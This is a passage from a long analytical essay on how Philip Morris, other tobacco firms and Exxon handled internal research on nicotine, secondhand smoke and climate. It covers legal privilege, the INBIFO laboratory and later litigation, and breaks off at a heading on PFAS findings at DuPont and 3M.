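In March 1994 Congressman Henry Waxman released the unpublished paper, a few weeks before DeNoble testified to his subcommittee. Philip Morris denied that it had suppressed the research or that the research had found nicotine to be addictive. Its statement, which the Los Angeles Times' *Nicotine Study Suppressed, Waxman Says* reported, made three further points:

- The company had never sought an injunction against any of DeNoble's work.
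- It knew of one occasion on which he had skipped its manuscript review, and it had told him not to publish until he completed it.
- He had published dozens of papers, five of them based on his nicotine research at Philip Morris.

The company had a fair point about addiction. The Deseret News reported that Philip Morris's researchers had concluded nicotine was addictive five years before the Surgeon General did. That overstated the experiment, which tested whether rats would press a lever. But DeNoble did not make that claim in his testimony. He volunteered that nicotine was a weak reinforcer and that the rats had shown no withdrawal.

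The rest of the reply is weaker. The company may well not have sought an injunction, but a threat was enough to make DeNoble withdraw the paper. He did submit papers without permission in 1986, but only after he had asked for it and been refused. The 1983 paper had passed the company's review before he was ordered to withdraw it. The brain paper may be one of the five publications, and it reached print against the company's wishes. Even if Philip Morris had approved all five, their readers would not have learned that rats worked for nicotine without food.

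Peter Rowell, a pharmacologist who testified for the tobacco companies, had a better argument. In *Joint Defendants' Written Direct Examination of Peter P. Rowell, Ph.D*, he acknowledged that DeNoble had improved the self-administration method but said the results only confirmed what other scientists had already published. Rowell had earned about $175,000 from tobacco litigation by the end of 2004, but DeNoble agreed with him on several points, including that earlier researchers had found tolerance to nicotine.

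Jack Henningfield, a NIDA scientist who had known DeNoble since their training in Minnesota, told the Deseret News that the withdrawal set the field back at least six years, until Canadian researchers did similar work. The two views are compatible if the method was the new part, since the withdrawal would then have kept that method from other laboratories.

Rowell's argument also conflicts with what the companies' lawyer wrote in 1983, that the industry's position was that nobody had demonstrated tolerance to nicotine. Two decades later, the companies' own expert testified that scientists had demonstrated it before DeNoble and Mele did.

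### From safer cigarette to legal risk

Philip Morris had reason to go to such lengths to keep the findings quiet, even if they were largely known already, because a company can dispute an outside scientist's experiment in front of a jury much more easily than its own. Herbert Barry, the journal's editor, told the Los Angeles Times that the company did not want its own scientists publishing evidence that nicotine was addictive or harmful.

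The industry's defence in smokers' lawsuits depended on personal choice. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* quotes an internal memo from the Tobacco Institute, the companies' trade association, that described addiction as the most potent weapon an opposing lawyer could have, because a company could not defend smoking as a free choice if the smoker was addicted. A company lawyer was still worried about this in 1994, when he warned Philip Morris's directors that a government finding of addiction could change how jurors thought about choice. His speech appears in SourceWatch's *Privileged and Confidential Presentation to the Board*.

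The search for an analogue was a legal risk even before the rat experiments began. Cigarette companies told juries that nobody had proved smoking dangerous, and that any risks were inherent in the product and beyond their control. A company that sold a safer cigarette would be admitting that its other brands were dangerous and that it could have reduced the danger. Liggett, another cigarette maker, had spent more than twenty years on a catalyst to destroy cancer-causing compounds in smoke. It dropped the project around 1979 because of this legal risk, according to its former assistant research director.

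DeNoble's assignment and his results each undermined a different defence. While few smokers were suing, Philip Morris could treat the laboratory as a source of new products. Once the lawsuits multiplied, every experiment could become evidence, and a safer cigarette was still years from earning money.

Withholding the paper may have helped Philip Morris in court. In 1988 the jury in the Cipollone case found the company not liable, partly because jurors did not believe that Rose Cipollone had been addicted. One of her family's lawyers later said the paper would have been helpful, though nobody can know whether it would have changed the verdict.

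DeNoble came to believe that Philip Morris had never been committed to a safer cigarette. Judge Kessler found in 2006 that the companies had suppressed research, but that the government had not proved they deliberately chose not to sell less hazardous cigarettes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. The work on 2'-methylnicotine does not show whether DeNoble was right, because his group had tested it only in animals and had trouble getting enough of the analogues to continue.

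## How tobacco companies used lawyers and overseas laboratories

In March 1980 William Dunn, who recruited DeNoble that year, described the cigarette industry's defense when the families of dead smokers sued. The companies told courts that they knew of no relationship between smoking and disease, and that "within our laboratories no work is being conducted on biological systems". The claim about laboratories was already false, because Philip Morris had owned a laboratory in Germany since 1970 that tested smoke on animals. DeNoble soon began experimenting on rats in Virginia as well.

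Tobacco companies had two main ways of keeping research on the harms of their products out of court. They involved lawyers so they could claim the research was confidential legal work, and they had it done abroad, where an American plaintiff would struggle to find it.

### What a lawyer can keep secret

A company can also claim work-product protection, which covers material that lawyers, or people working for them, prepare for a lawsuit. This protection is weaker than attorney-client privilege because a court can order the company to hand over the material if the other side has an exceptional need for it.

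Both protections apply only if someone created the document mainly for legal advice or litigation, as the law professors Imwinkelried and McCall (1999) explain in *Minnesota v. Philip Morris, Inc*. They don't cover a study that the company would have done anyway to improve its product or answer its critics.

Telling a fact to a lawyer does not make the fact secret. Suppose a chemist finds that smoke from a new cigarette gives rats tumours, and writes to the company's lawyer to ask whether it must warn customers. The letter and the lawyer's answer are probably privileged, but the finding itself and the laboratory report are not, even if the chemist attaches a copy of the report to the letter.

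A company can lose attorney-client privilege even for genuine legal advice under the crime-fraud exception, which a judge has also applied to Meta. Most courts apply the exception only if the client sought the advice to commit a future crime or fraud, so a company that asks a lawyer how to defend itself over an old fraud keeps its privilege.

### Research that lawyers chose

In January 1954 the major cigarette companies except Liggett published a newspaper statement promising to support research into "all phases of tobacco use and health". They set up a joint body, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, to fund the research. Much of the evidence about lawyers' role in the council comes from the 1997 *Report of Special Master* by Mark Gehan, whom a Minnesota court appointed to examine the industry's privilege claims. The report covers both the plaintiffs' evidence and the companies'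 rebuttal.

British tobacco scientists who visited the United States in 1964 reported that a committee of lawyers decided the industry's policy on research and had become "the most powerful group in the smoking and health situation". In 1978 Sheldon Sommers, who chaired the scientific advisory board of the Council for Tobacco Research, complained that he could not understand the legal advice he was getting and suggested renaming the organization the "Council for Legally Permitted Tobacco Research".

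The council's main programme was nevertheless fairly conventional. Scientists applied for grants, and the advisory board, mostly university researchers, ranked the applications. By 1996 the council had given about $282 million to some 1,100 scientists, and its grants and contracts had led to about 6,100 publications. Some of these linked smoking to lung cancer and emphysema, and the Surgeon General's reports cited more than 250 of them. Gehan saw no evidence that the council had ever stopped a grant holder from publishing.

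From about 1966 to 1990 the council also administered "special projects", which the companies' litigation lawyers selected to support the industry in lawsuits, in Congress and before regulators. The money came from a separate budget. The advisory board did not review the projects, but the council's scientific director had to agree that each had scientific merit. Several of the researchers swore that they had been free to publish and that nobody had tried to influence their results.

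Judges disagreed about what the special projects were for. In a 1992 New Jersey case, Judge Sarokin concluded that the industry had used them to shield potentially adverse results. Gehan found no evidence of this in the Minnesota record. The companies claimed privilege for communications about the projects, but not for reports of the research.

If Gehan was right, the problem with the special projects was how the lawyers selected them. Suppose lawyers pay ten honest scientists to study ten possible causes of lung cancer other than smoking, and all ten publish everything they find. A jury that hears from them may still conclude that the cause is an open question, because nobody paid the scientists to study cigarettes. *Decades of Deceit* (Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton, 1999) quotes a related 1997 ruling by a Washington State court, which thought it could infer fraud because the public was so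 unlikely to be able to tell which projects the companies had directed.

The companies also agreed to limit their own research. In 1968 Helmut Wakeham, Philip Morris's head of research, referred to a "gentlemans agreement" that no company would do biological experiments on smoke in its own laboratories. When Philip Morris's president, Joseph Cullman, learned that R.J. Reynolds was doing such experiments, he complained to its president. Reynolds had been exposing rodents to smoke in a section called the Mouse House, and had early signs that smoke caused emphysema. Imwinkelried and McCall recount that Reynolds closed the section at short notice and dismissed all 26 scientists.

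### Brown & Williamson's plan for BAT's reports

Scientists at British American Tobacco (BAT), the British parent of Brown & Williamson, wrote frankly about smoking. One of them, S.J. Green, concluded in 1976 that smoking made certain diseases more common in certain groups of people, and complained that legal considerations dominated the industry's public position. If Brown & Williamson kept such reports in its American files, a smoker's lawyer could obtain them through discovery.

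In November 1979 Kendrick Wells, a lawyer at Brown & Williamson, sent the company's head of law, Ernest Pepples, a plan for handling BAT's scientific reports. Wells wanted to give them "some degree of protection" against discovery, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Once-Secret Files May Torch Tobacco Defense*. Under the plan, BAT would send its documents "without attempting to distinguish which were and which were not litigation documents". Gehan treated the memo as evidence that lawyers had tried to create privileges. The memo is a proposal, so it does not show how many reports the company handled this way.

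The plan was legally weak because privilege depends on the purpose of each document, and Wells proposed to ignore it. But even a weak claim can keep a document hidden for years, because the other side cannot read it and has to rely on the company's description. In the Minnesota case, the industry claimed privilege over some 230,000 documents. According to Ciresi and colleagues, who represented the plaintiffs, R.J. Reynolds described more than 6,800 of them only in phrases such as "scientific research". Brown & Williamson used one stock phrase about legal advice for hundreds more.

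Lawyers also helped decide which research BAT's Australian company kept. The company had a "document retention policy" from 1985, and three English lawyers went to a scientific library to apply it. An Australian judge quoted in IDM's *US Tobacco Ruling* asked why the company had sent lawyers rather than scientists to judge the value of research. On the evidence so far, he thought the company had adopted the policy for the purpose of a fraud.

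### The laboratory in Cologne

Wakeham wanted Philip Morris to know more about its products than anyone else, so that outside research would not surprise it. In 1969 he proposed a biological laboratory inside the company. Cullman had serious reservations, but in February 1970 he accepted contract research in Europe as "relatively lacking in risk and unattractive repercussions in this country". That spring INBIFO, a laboratory in Cologne, came up for sale. Wakeham recommended buying it because Philip Morris could do things there that it was reluctant to do in the United States.

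Philip Morris bought INBIFO through a Swiss subsidiary so that its own involvement would not be obvious. In 1972 it set up a system for working with the laboratory at a distance:

1. Philip Morris decided which studies INBIFO would do.
2. It sent samples to its Swiss subsidiary in Neuchâtel, which forwarded them to Cologne.
3. INBIFO's results went to Ragnar Rylander, a professor at a Swedish university, whom the Swiss subsidiary paid as a consultant.
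4. Rylander passed them on to Thomas Osdene at Philip Morris, the research director who later told DeNoble to withdraw his paper.
5. Philip Morris returned INBIFO's written reports after reading them and kept no copies.

In 1977 a researcher in Switzerland suggested sending samples straight to INBIFO, the laboratory in Cologne. Robert Seligman, a senior research executive, reprimanded him and told him to retrieve every copy of his letter. Seligman wrote that Philip Morris had "gone to great pains to eliminate any written contact with INBIFO", and that if the Swiss route was unacceptable, the company could consider a dummy mailing address in Cologne. In a handwritten note, Osdene asked for important documents to be sent to his home, where he would act on them and destroy them.

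Ian Uydess, a former Philip Morris employee who had worked with Osdene, stated in 1996 that hardly anyone at the company knew anything about INBIFO. He thought an "inner company" was doing the sensitive work on smoking and health. A company may have ordinary reasons to use a foreign laboratory, such as cost or expertise, and to keep product tests from competitors, but competition is a poor explanation for hiding the laboratory from the company's own staff.

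### What INBIFO found about sidestream smoke

A smoker inhales mainstream smoke through the cigarette. Sidestream smoke rises from the burning end and makes up most of the smoke that other people in the room breathe. It forms at a lower temperature than mainstream smoke and does not pass through a filter.

INBIFO compared mainstream and sidestream smoke in rats over 21 days and reported the results in 1982. All the rats were exhausted after each day's exposure. Those that breathed mainstream smoke recovered by the next morning, but those that breathed sidestream smoke still had shaggy fur and made whistling and rattling sounds. They also had more severe damage to the lining of the nose. INBIFO's scientists estimated that mainstream smoke would need to contain three times as many particles to cause reactions as strong.

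For a related report, INBIFO measured body weight, food intake, temperature and breathing rate, and found that it took two to four times as much mainstream smoke as sidestream smoke to produce the same effects. A later study by other researchers, *Sidestream cigarette smoke effects on cardiovascular responses in conscious rats*, describes fresh sidestream smoke as two to six times more toxic per gram than mainstream smoke when inhaled. Rylander recognised that the early results were important, and in January 1982 he wrote to Osdene that nobody had ever seen such extensive hardening of tissue in the noses of these animals.

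These figures compare equal amounts of smoke, but a person sitting near a smoker breathes much less smoke than the smoker does, so the figures cannot show how many non-smokers become ill. They do undermine the assumption that secondhand smoke is just a diluted version of what the smoker inhales. That finding was important in the 1980s, when governments were deciding whether to restrict smoking in public places.

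INBIFO wrote more than 800 scientific reports on sidestream smoke between 1981 and 1989, but its researchers appear to have published no paper on the subject until 1994. Even then, they do not seem to have published their findings on sidestream smoke's greater toxicity in a journal. Philip Morris was responsible for about 80 per cent of the laboratory's work, yet only eight of the 53 papers INBIFO published from 1972 to 1989 mentioned tobacco, cigarettes, nicotine or lung cancer in their titles. Several of its papers questioned the chemical markers that other scientists used to measure exposure to smoke, and one linked lung cancer to green tea.

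In 1997 a Philip Morris executive asked two colleagues to make sure INBIFO's studies of second-hand smoke went to scientific journals, and said that publishing some of them was critically important. His reasons are unclear. In April 2002 Philip Morris was still denying in an American court that second-hand smoke causes disease.

### How the courts obtained the documents

In the New Jersey case, *Haines v. Liggett Group*, the plaintiff wanted about 1,500 documents on the special projects. A magistrate and a special master upheld the companies' privilege claims. Judge Sarokin overruled them in 1992 under the crime-fraud exception, but an appeals court reversed him on procedural grounds. It also removed him from the case because he had written that the tobacco industry might be "the king of concealment and disinformation". The plaintiff's law firm asked to withdraw before any court had settled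 the privilege claims.

Ciresi and colleagues say the industry's delaying tactics exhausted the firm. They are hardly neutral, but they quote a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds, who wrote in 1988 that the company won such cases by making its opponent spend all of his money.

Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross, which had more money to spend, sued in August 1994 to recover the cost of treating smokers and eventually obtained about 35 million pages. Judge Kenneth Fitzpatrick called Philip Morris's failure to search INBIFO's files "an egregious attempt to hide information relevant to this action". The distance between Richmond and Cologne had hindered the plaintiffs, but it gave Philip Morris no legal right to withhold the files. The company's lawyers had known this since at least 1990, when the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon advised that INBIFO's documents were not immune from discovery.

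In May 1997 Fitzpatrick ruled that the plaintiffs had made a threshold showing of crime or fraud. He cautioned that he had not concluded that either had occurred, as the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firms Must Turn Over More Documents* reported. Nobody could feasibly read all 230,000 documents, so Fitzpatrick had the parties divide them into categories, and Gehan read a sample from each. In February 1998 Gehan recommended releasing about 39,000, or one in six. Imwinkelried and McCall set out his two main grounds:

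- The research was not privileged. The companies had a duty to study the safety of their product and warn customers, and they had told the public that they were doing so. They had reason to do the research whether or not anyone sued.
- Many communications between the council and the lawyers would normally have been privileged, but they fell under the crime-fraud exception. The companies had promised to publish all relevant research while planning to release only what helped them.

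Bob Weber, a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds, objected in the Minnesota Daily that a court should not take away privilege without looking at the documents. The criticism was fair because a sample can miss a letter containing ordinary legal advice. But the companies had made a full reading impractical by claiming privilege over so many documents, and the sampling left most of their claims intact.

On 7 March 1998, Fitzpatrick ordered the companies to release the documents. The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firms Ordered to Give Up Secret Files* (1998) called the order a devastating defeat for the industry. The US Supreme Court refused to delay the release, and the companies handed them over in April. They settled on 8 May, just before the case went to the jury, so the jury never decided whether they had committed fraud. Minnesota was to receive an estimated $6.1 billion over 25 years.

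Judge Kessler did decide that question in the federal racketeering case. She heard nine months of trial, while a judge applying the crime-fraud exception needs only enough evidence to justify opening the files. In her *Final Opinion* (2006), which an appeals court affirmed in relevant part, she found that the companies had suppressed research and destroyed documents. She accepted the government's case that they had wanted to keep the public from knowing the dangers of smoking and to protect themselves in lawsuits.

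### The case for privilege

Companies may investigate less if their opponents can use every candid assessment against them. Imwinkelried and McCall agreed that Gehan was right to release the tobacco research, but worried about how his reasoning would affect more responsible companies. A manufacturer that waits for an accident and then has its lawyer hire an expert can often keep the expert's report confidential, while one that studies the hazard before anyone is hurt gets no protection because it had a business reason to do the work.

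The professors proposed a privilege for self-critical analysis. Most American states already protect hospital reviews of medical errors, so that doctors will speak frankly about what went wrong. In 1999 only a minority of jurisdictions recognised a general privilege like this for companies. Under the professors' version, a company would lose the protection if it misled people by disclosing only part of its research, so the tobacco companies would still have had to hand over their files.

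The tobacco record supports part of this argument. Wakeham wrote that the "liability suit situation" had kept the industry's scientists from making a vital contribution to research on smoking and health. In 1983 a tobacco lawyer advised against even doing research like DeNoble's. If a reliable legal privilege had protected such research, Philip Morris might have kept DeNoble's laboratory open.

INBIFO's history suggests that secrecy alone does not bring the public much benefit. Its scientists worked in almost complete confidentiality for two decades, did a great deal of research and described the results candidly. Philip Morris still did not warn anyone about sidestream smoke. A privilege may persuade a company to look for a hazard, but it gives the company no reason to tell the people exposed to it.

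A narrower privilege could avoid some of this problem by protecting opinions but not results. American courts can similarly protect government officials' advice and recommendations while ordering the release of the underlying facts. Under such a rule, Philip Morris could have kept its executives' discussion of the 1982 rat study confidential but would have had to give the measurements to anyone entitled to discovery.

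## Exxon's climate research, 1977 to the present lawsuits

In 1979, Exxon had professional photographers film its carbon dioxide research so that it could show the work to shareholders, whereas Philip Morris hid its Cologne laboratory even from most of its own staff. Exxon also let its scientists publish what they learned about fossil fuels and the climate. The dispute over its conduct is mainly about what it said outside the scientific literature.

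### The briefing and the supertanker

In 1977 James Black, a senior scientist at Exxon's research company, warned the chairman, the president and the senior vice-presidents that carbon dioxide was building up in the atmosphere and would warm the planet. He said a continued rise could harm people and the environment. According to Inside Climate News' *Exxon Believed Deep Dive Into Climate Research Would Protect Its Business*, part of the 2015 series by Banerjee and colleagues, scientists at the time did not know how much of the extra carbon dioxide came from fossil fuels and how much from clearing forests, or how quickly the oceans could absorb it.

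Exxon had a commercial interest in how much deforestation contributed to the buildup of carbon dioxide and how quickly the oceans absorbed the gas. If deforestation caused half the buildup, the energy industry would not have to make all the cuts in emissions. The industry would also have more time if the oceans absorbed the gas quickly.

In August 1979 Exxon put instruments on the tanker Esso Atlantic, then the fourth-largest ship in the world, which sailed between the Persian Gulf and the Gulf of Mexico. The flow of carbon dioxide between air and sea depends on the difference in the gas's pressure between them and on how easily it crosses the surface, which varies with wind and waves. The instruments measured the pressure difference along the route. Exxon planned to use drilling ships, which stayed in one place for months, to measure how easily the gas crossed the surface.

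Two Columbia University geochemists, Wallace Broecker and Taro Takahashi, joined Exxon's climate research on condition that they could publish whatever they found. In agreeing to this, Exxon gave up the kind of control that General Motors had held over when the Bureau of Mines released its leaded gasoline tests.

In March 1979 Exxon showed a federal agency slides that described the goal of its tanker research as determining the likelihood of a global greenhouse effect. This is hard to reconcile with an Exxon spokesman's claim in 2015 that the research "had nothing to do with CO2 emissions". The slides accompany *Written Statement to the Congressional Oversight Committee* (Garvey, 2019), the testimony of the engineer who ran the measurements.

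### Why Exxon cut the budget

Henry Shaw, who led the work, argued in November 1979 for "a very aggressive defensive program" of climate research, because laws affecting Exxon's business would probably pass. By January 1981 the company's planners no longer expected such laws soon, partly because, they wrote, nobody had proved that the problem required immediate action. In a scoping study, they recommended against a larger programme, adding that government money was unlikely, the necessary skills were scarce and the extra benefits would be few.

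Exxon cut its climate research budget in 1982. Inside Climate News' *Exxon Made Deep Cuts in Climate Research Budget in the 1980s* reproduces a memo of 18 June that year from A.M. Natkin, who coordinated environmental affairs at headquarters. The 1982 budget for carbon dioxide research would fall immediately from $900,000 to $385,000, and the 1983 budget would be $150,000. Natkin thought this was enough to keep some in-house experts who could follow the science and answer enquiries. The budget for 1985 and 1986 was at most $250,000 a year.

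Garvey connected the end of the tanker project with the collapse of the oil market around 1982, which led Exxon to lay off staff across the corporation. That explanation is compatible with Exxon no longer expecting climate laws. But even $900,000 was only about 0.15 per cent of the more than $600 million Exxon spent each year on research and development, so the company could presumably have afforded to continue if it had still expected such laws.

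Exxon ended the project abruptly, before the team had finished processing the measurements. By then the team had published one paper, about the instruments. Other scientists eventually benefited from the data through studies Takahashi published in 1990 and 2009, but the first came eight years after the cancellation.

The recorded reasons for the cuts do not include unwelcome results. Exxon also kept its climate modellers, whose results were at least as awkward for an oil company.

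### Cohen's case for publishing

Roger Cohen, who directed Exxon's laboratory for theoretical and mathematical sciences, summarised the modelling in a letter to Natkin on 2 September 1982. He reported a clear scientific consensus that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C.

The letter, now public along with others from Exxon, also describes how the modellers had tested an objection to that consensus. Reginald Newell of MIT had noted that tropical seas seemed to have stayed at nearly the same temperature for hundreds of millions of years. He proposed that extra heat there mostly evaporated water instead of warming it, which might greatly reduce global warming. Exxon would have had good reason to welcome that result, but its scientists did not find it when they put the effect into a simple climate model. The effect limited warming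 near the equator, but greater warming at the poles offset this, and the global average stayed within the consensus range.

Cohen recommended publication, though he warned that it might attract media attention because of the connection between Exxon's main business and carbon dioxide. TheBlaze (2015) quoted him as writing that the company's "ethical responsibility is to permit the publication of our research", and that anything else would breach its public position on honesty and integrity. He enclosed a timetable of talks and papers, some of which still needed formal clearance. Exxon evidently gave clearance, because three peer-reviewed studies had appeared by the mid-1980s.

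Ten months later Philip Morris, worried about smokers' lawsuits, made DeNoble withdraw his paper. Nobody was suing Exxon over the climate, and Cohen's results agreed with those of university scientists, so Exxon would have gained little by withholding them.

From 1986 to 1990, Exxon published no peer-reviewed climate research. Inside Climate News noted that climate change was becoming a political issue in those same years. The gap may be a delayed effect of the budget cuts, since doing less research leads to fewer papers a few years later. Exxon's scientists were publishing again in the 1990s.

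### How accurate the projections were

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) reviews 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers and identifies 16 projections of global temperature, which appeared in seven internal memos and five papers from 1977 to 2003. Company scientists produced 12 of the projections with models they built or ran themselves, usually with academic co-authors, and took the other four from outside research.

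The researchers first compared rates of warming by fitting a straight line to each projection and another to the temperatures later observed, in most cases up to 2019. They counted a projection as consistent with observations if the 95 per cent margin of error for the difference between the two slopes included zero. Exxon's projections averaged 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade, and a set of 18 academic and government projections averaged 0.19 ± 0.03°C.

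A good model can still forecast the wrong temperature if its makers guess wrongly how much fuel people will burn. The researchers therefore also compared how much warming each model produced for a given radiative forcing, which is the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap. In essence they calculated

warming per doubling of carbon dioxide = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF

where ΔT is the warming in degrees, ΔF is the added forcing in watts per square metre, and 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling. Suppose a model projects 0.6 degrees of warming from 1.2 watts of forcing, but people burn more fuel than expected and the world warms by 0.9 degrees under 1.8 watts. The forecast was a third too low. But the formula gives 1.85 degrees per doubling in both cases, so the model was right about how the climate responds.

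The researchers reported that 63 to 83 per cent of the projections were consistent with later warming. Both figures come from the first test, which ten of the 16 projections passed (63 per cent). Several projections came from the same graph, and counting each graph or table once gives ten of 12 (83 per cent). On the second test, the figure is 75 per cent by either count.

They also gave each projection a skill score, which measures how much more accurate it was than a forecast of no change. If the world warms by 0.8 degrees, a forecast of no change is wrong by 0.8 degrees. A projection of 0.6 degrees is wrong by only 0.2, a quarter as much, so its skill score is 75 per cent. A perfect projection scores 100 per cent, and a projection of 2 degrees scores below zero because it is less accurate than assuming no change. The real calculation uses the errors over the whole period.

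The 16 projections averaged 67 per cent on both tests, and those from the company's own models averaged 72 and 75 per cent. The academic and government projections averaged 69 per cent. The worst was the projection Black had shown executives in 1977, which overestimated the warming and scored minus 49 per cent on the second test.

These results are good, but seven of the 16 projections came from a single 1985 model, so they are not 16 separate successes. Exxon's scientists knew about as much as academic scientists, and most of what they knew was available in journals.

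### What the public heard

In 1988 an Exxon memo set out a public affairs strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. *Exxon Confirmed Global Warming Consensus in 1982 with In-House Climate Models* (Song, Banerjee and Hasemyer, 2015) found that from 1989 the company's leaders repeatedly argued that uncertainty made climate models useless for important policy decisions.

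In 2017, Supran and Oreskes measured the gap between Exxon's research and its public messages. They classified 187 documents from 1977 to 2014, including internal papers, journal articles and advertorials, which are paid newspaper advertisements written like opinion columns. They found that 83 per cent of the journal articles and 80 per cent of the internal documents acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by people. Only 12 per cent of the advertorials did, while 81 per cent expressed doubt.

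ExxonMobil objected that this method mixed two companies. Exxon and Mobil merged only in 1999, and the earlier advertorials were Mobil's, while most of the early research was Exxon's. The classification also depended on the judgement of Supran and Oreskes, who have given expert help to some plaintiffs suing oil companies.

The objection about the merger is partly valid for the years before it. In a June 1983 report, Mobil's environmental staff called the effects of rising carbon dioxide "controversial" and listed theories that pointed to less warming. (Connecticut's government has put the report online with the letters from Exxon.) Mobil's advertisements in the 1990s were therefore closer to the views of its own staff than to those of Exxon's scientists. After the merger, one company was responsible for both the papers and the advertisements.

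Supran and colleagues also compared the company's scientific work with individual public statements. Lee Raymond ran Exxon and then ExxonMobil, and Rex Tillerson succeeded him.

| In company research | In public |
|---|---|
| 1977: carbon dioxide would make the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years | 1997: Raymond questioned whether the Earth was warming and recalled 1970s predictions of an ice age |
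| 1979–1985: eleven documents predicted that human-caused warming would be detectable around 2000, give or take five years | 2004: ExxonMobil said that uncertainties still limited its ability to judge the human role |
| 1982: carbon dioxide at 600 parts per million would mean 1.3°C more warming than at 450 | 2015: Tillerson said nobody really knew the difference, because the models "simply are not that good" |

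Of the four decisions described at the start, Exxon therefore did well on whether to publish and badly on whether to tell authorities and the public the same thing. Publishing in journals did little to correct its public messages, because far more people read newspapers than geophysics papers, but it did give the company a good answer to anyone who accused it of hiding its research.

### Exxon's defence

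ExxonMobil spokesman Richard Keil pointed out in 2015 that the company's scientists had produced more than 50 peer-reviewed papers. In an article archived by InfluenceMap, he said their conclusions had always been within the scientific mainstream. The 2023 study largely supports his account of the scientists, but the complaint concerns executives and advertisements. WBUR (2016) reported that Justin Anderson, a lawyer for ExxonMobil, said there was "nothing misleading or false" about either the company's research or its communications with consumers and investors.

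In December 2020 Anderson, in *Affidavit of Justin Anderson*, accused the Massachusetts attorney general of quoting Exxon's old memos selectively. Three of his examples are:

- The attorney general claimed that Exxon had likened the effects of warming to "nuclear holocaust or world famine". The 1980 memo actually reported the view of an expert workshop that the problem was not as significant as either, and that society could adapt.
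- A 1979 study that the attorney general attributed to the company was by a summer intern, who thought too little was known to recommend a major change in energy use.
- In a November 1982 briefing, Exxon's environmental staff wrote that serious climate problems were unlikely until the late 21st century, and that changing energy use now would be premature.

The first correction is clearly right, and the other two show that many people at Exxon thought there was time. But the memos Anderson cites all date from 1979 to 1984. Exxon's staff were correct when they wrote in 1982 that there was no unambiguous evidence of warming yet, and their colleagues expected such evidence around 2000. The memos do not excuse Raymond, who said on television in 2005 that the science could not determine whether people were causing the warming.

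Robert Bradley and Richard Fulmer argued on the economics website Econlib that Exxon's decision to end the tanker project was reasonable because neither the company nor the government thought more research was worth the cost. This is fair, since an oil company has no general duty to pay for oceanography. They also argued that Exxon's doubts were in keeping with a time when the largest climate concern was global cooling. But Supran and colleagues cite a review which found that only about 14 per cent of the peer-reviewed literature from 1965 to 1977 anticipated cooling.

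### The lawsuits

In December 2019, after a trial, a New York state judge dismissed the attorney general's claim that Exxon had defrauded investors by hiding the true cost of climate regulation (Stempel, 2021). The case was about how Exxon had accounted for future rules on emissions, so the judge did not have to decide whether the company's advertisements had misled the public about the science.

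Massachusetts is suing Exxon over what it told both investors and consumers, and in June 2021 a court let the case go ahead. The two sides are still fighting over discovery. In April 2026 the company asked the court to limit the questions the state could ask Exxon's witnesses. Manganis (2026) reported in *Exxon Rips Mass. AG For Greenwash 'Fishing Expedition'* that the questions covered hundreds of topics, some going back nearly 50 years.

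Massachusetts disclosed some of its evidence that month to show why it wanted more. An opinion piece in Truthout describes two of the items. The first is a 1992 paper on how a warmer climate would affect Exxon's operations in the Beaufort Sea, north of Alaska and Canada. It predicted thinner ice, which would make offshore drilling "easier and less costly". The second is the sworn testimony of Joseph Weissman, a scientist in ExxonMobil's programme to make fuel from algae. He was shown a press release that presented algae fuel as a climate solution the company would soon produce at scale. He called its claims "patently false" and said he had told the company so.

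The piece openly favours the plaintiffs and quotes only short extracts. If the 1992 paper is as described, Exxon was planning its operations around predictions of warming while it stressed their uncertainty in public. Weissman's testimony concerns a different kind of claim, since the company was promoting a remedy that one of its scientists considered a dead end.

*Suncor v. Boulder County* could affect most of the other cases. In 2018 the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued Exxon and another oil company, Suncor, over the costs of wildfires, extreme heat and other effects of climate change. The plaintiffs argue that deceptive marketing increased the use of fossil fuels. Colorado's supreme court allowed the case to proceed in May 2025, the companies appealed, and the US Supreme Court heard arguments on 5 October 2026. *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil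 Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026) reports that more than two dozen similar claims may depend on the ruling.

The main question is whether federal law blocks the suit. National Law Review's *Suncor v. Boulder County* sets out both arguments. The companies say that a state harmed by pollution cannot apply its own law to pollution that began elsewhere. Boulder replies that it wants compensation for local injuries caused partly by deception, and is not trying to regulate anyone's emissions.

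CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit* reported that Justice Brett Kavanaugh repeatedly cited earlier rulings that treat interstate pollution as a federal matter. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson thought it was too early for the Court to review the case. Justice Samuel Alito is not taking part, so the Court could split four to four, which would leave the Colorado ruling in place.

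None of these outcomes would settle whether Exxon deceived anyone. But Boulder's lawyers can use discovery to seek more of the company's files only if federal law doesn't block the city's suit.

The Court had not ruled by 20 November 2026, when *How 3 Pending Cases May Reshape State GHG Liability Rules* (Andrée, Christensen and Paul, 2026) described the decision as forthcoming. Mondaq's *Climate Change and State Authority* says a ruling is expected before July 2027. A New Jersey court has paused an appeal in that state's climate case until the Court rules. In Washington State, two Native American tribes accuse oil companies of playing down the dangers of fossil fuels for decades. On 24 November, an appeals court official there refused the companies a quick review of the decision to let that suit continue, according to *Oil Titans Lose Quick Appeal Bid In Wash. Tribal Climate Case* (Adlin,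 2026).

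## DuPont, 3M and the duty to report findings about PFAS

Since 1977, section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act has required American chemical makers to tell the EPA when they learn that a chemical may be dangerous, whereas Exxon could choose whether to publish its climate research. When the requirement took effect, DuPont had been using one of the chemicals called PFAS for more than 25 years.

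PFAS are synthetic compounds of carbon and fluorine. They repel oil and water, which makes them useful on frying pans and carpets, but they hardly break down, so they persist in rivers, soil and blood. Chemists know of more than 12,000 of them, and the early research concentrated on two. One was PFOA, which DuPont's staff called C8. DuPont bought it from 3M and used it to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. 3M also made the other, PFOS, which was the basis of its stain repellent Scotchgard.

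### What the companies found, 1961–1981

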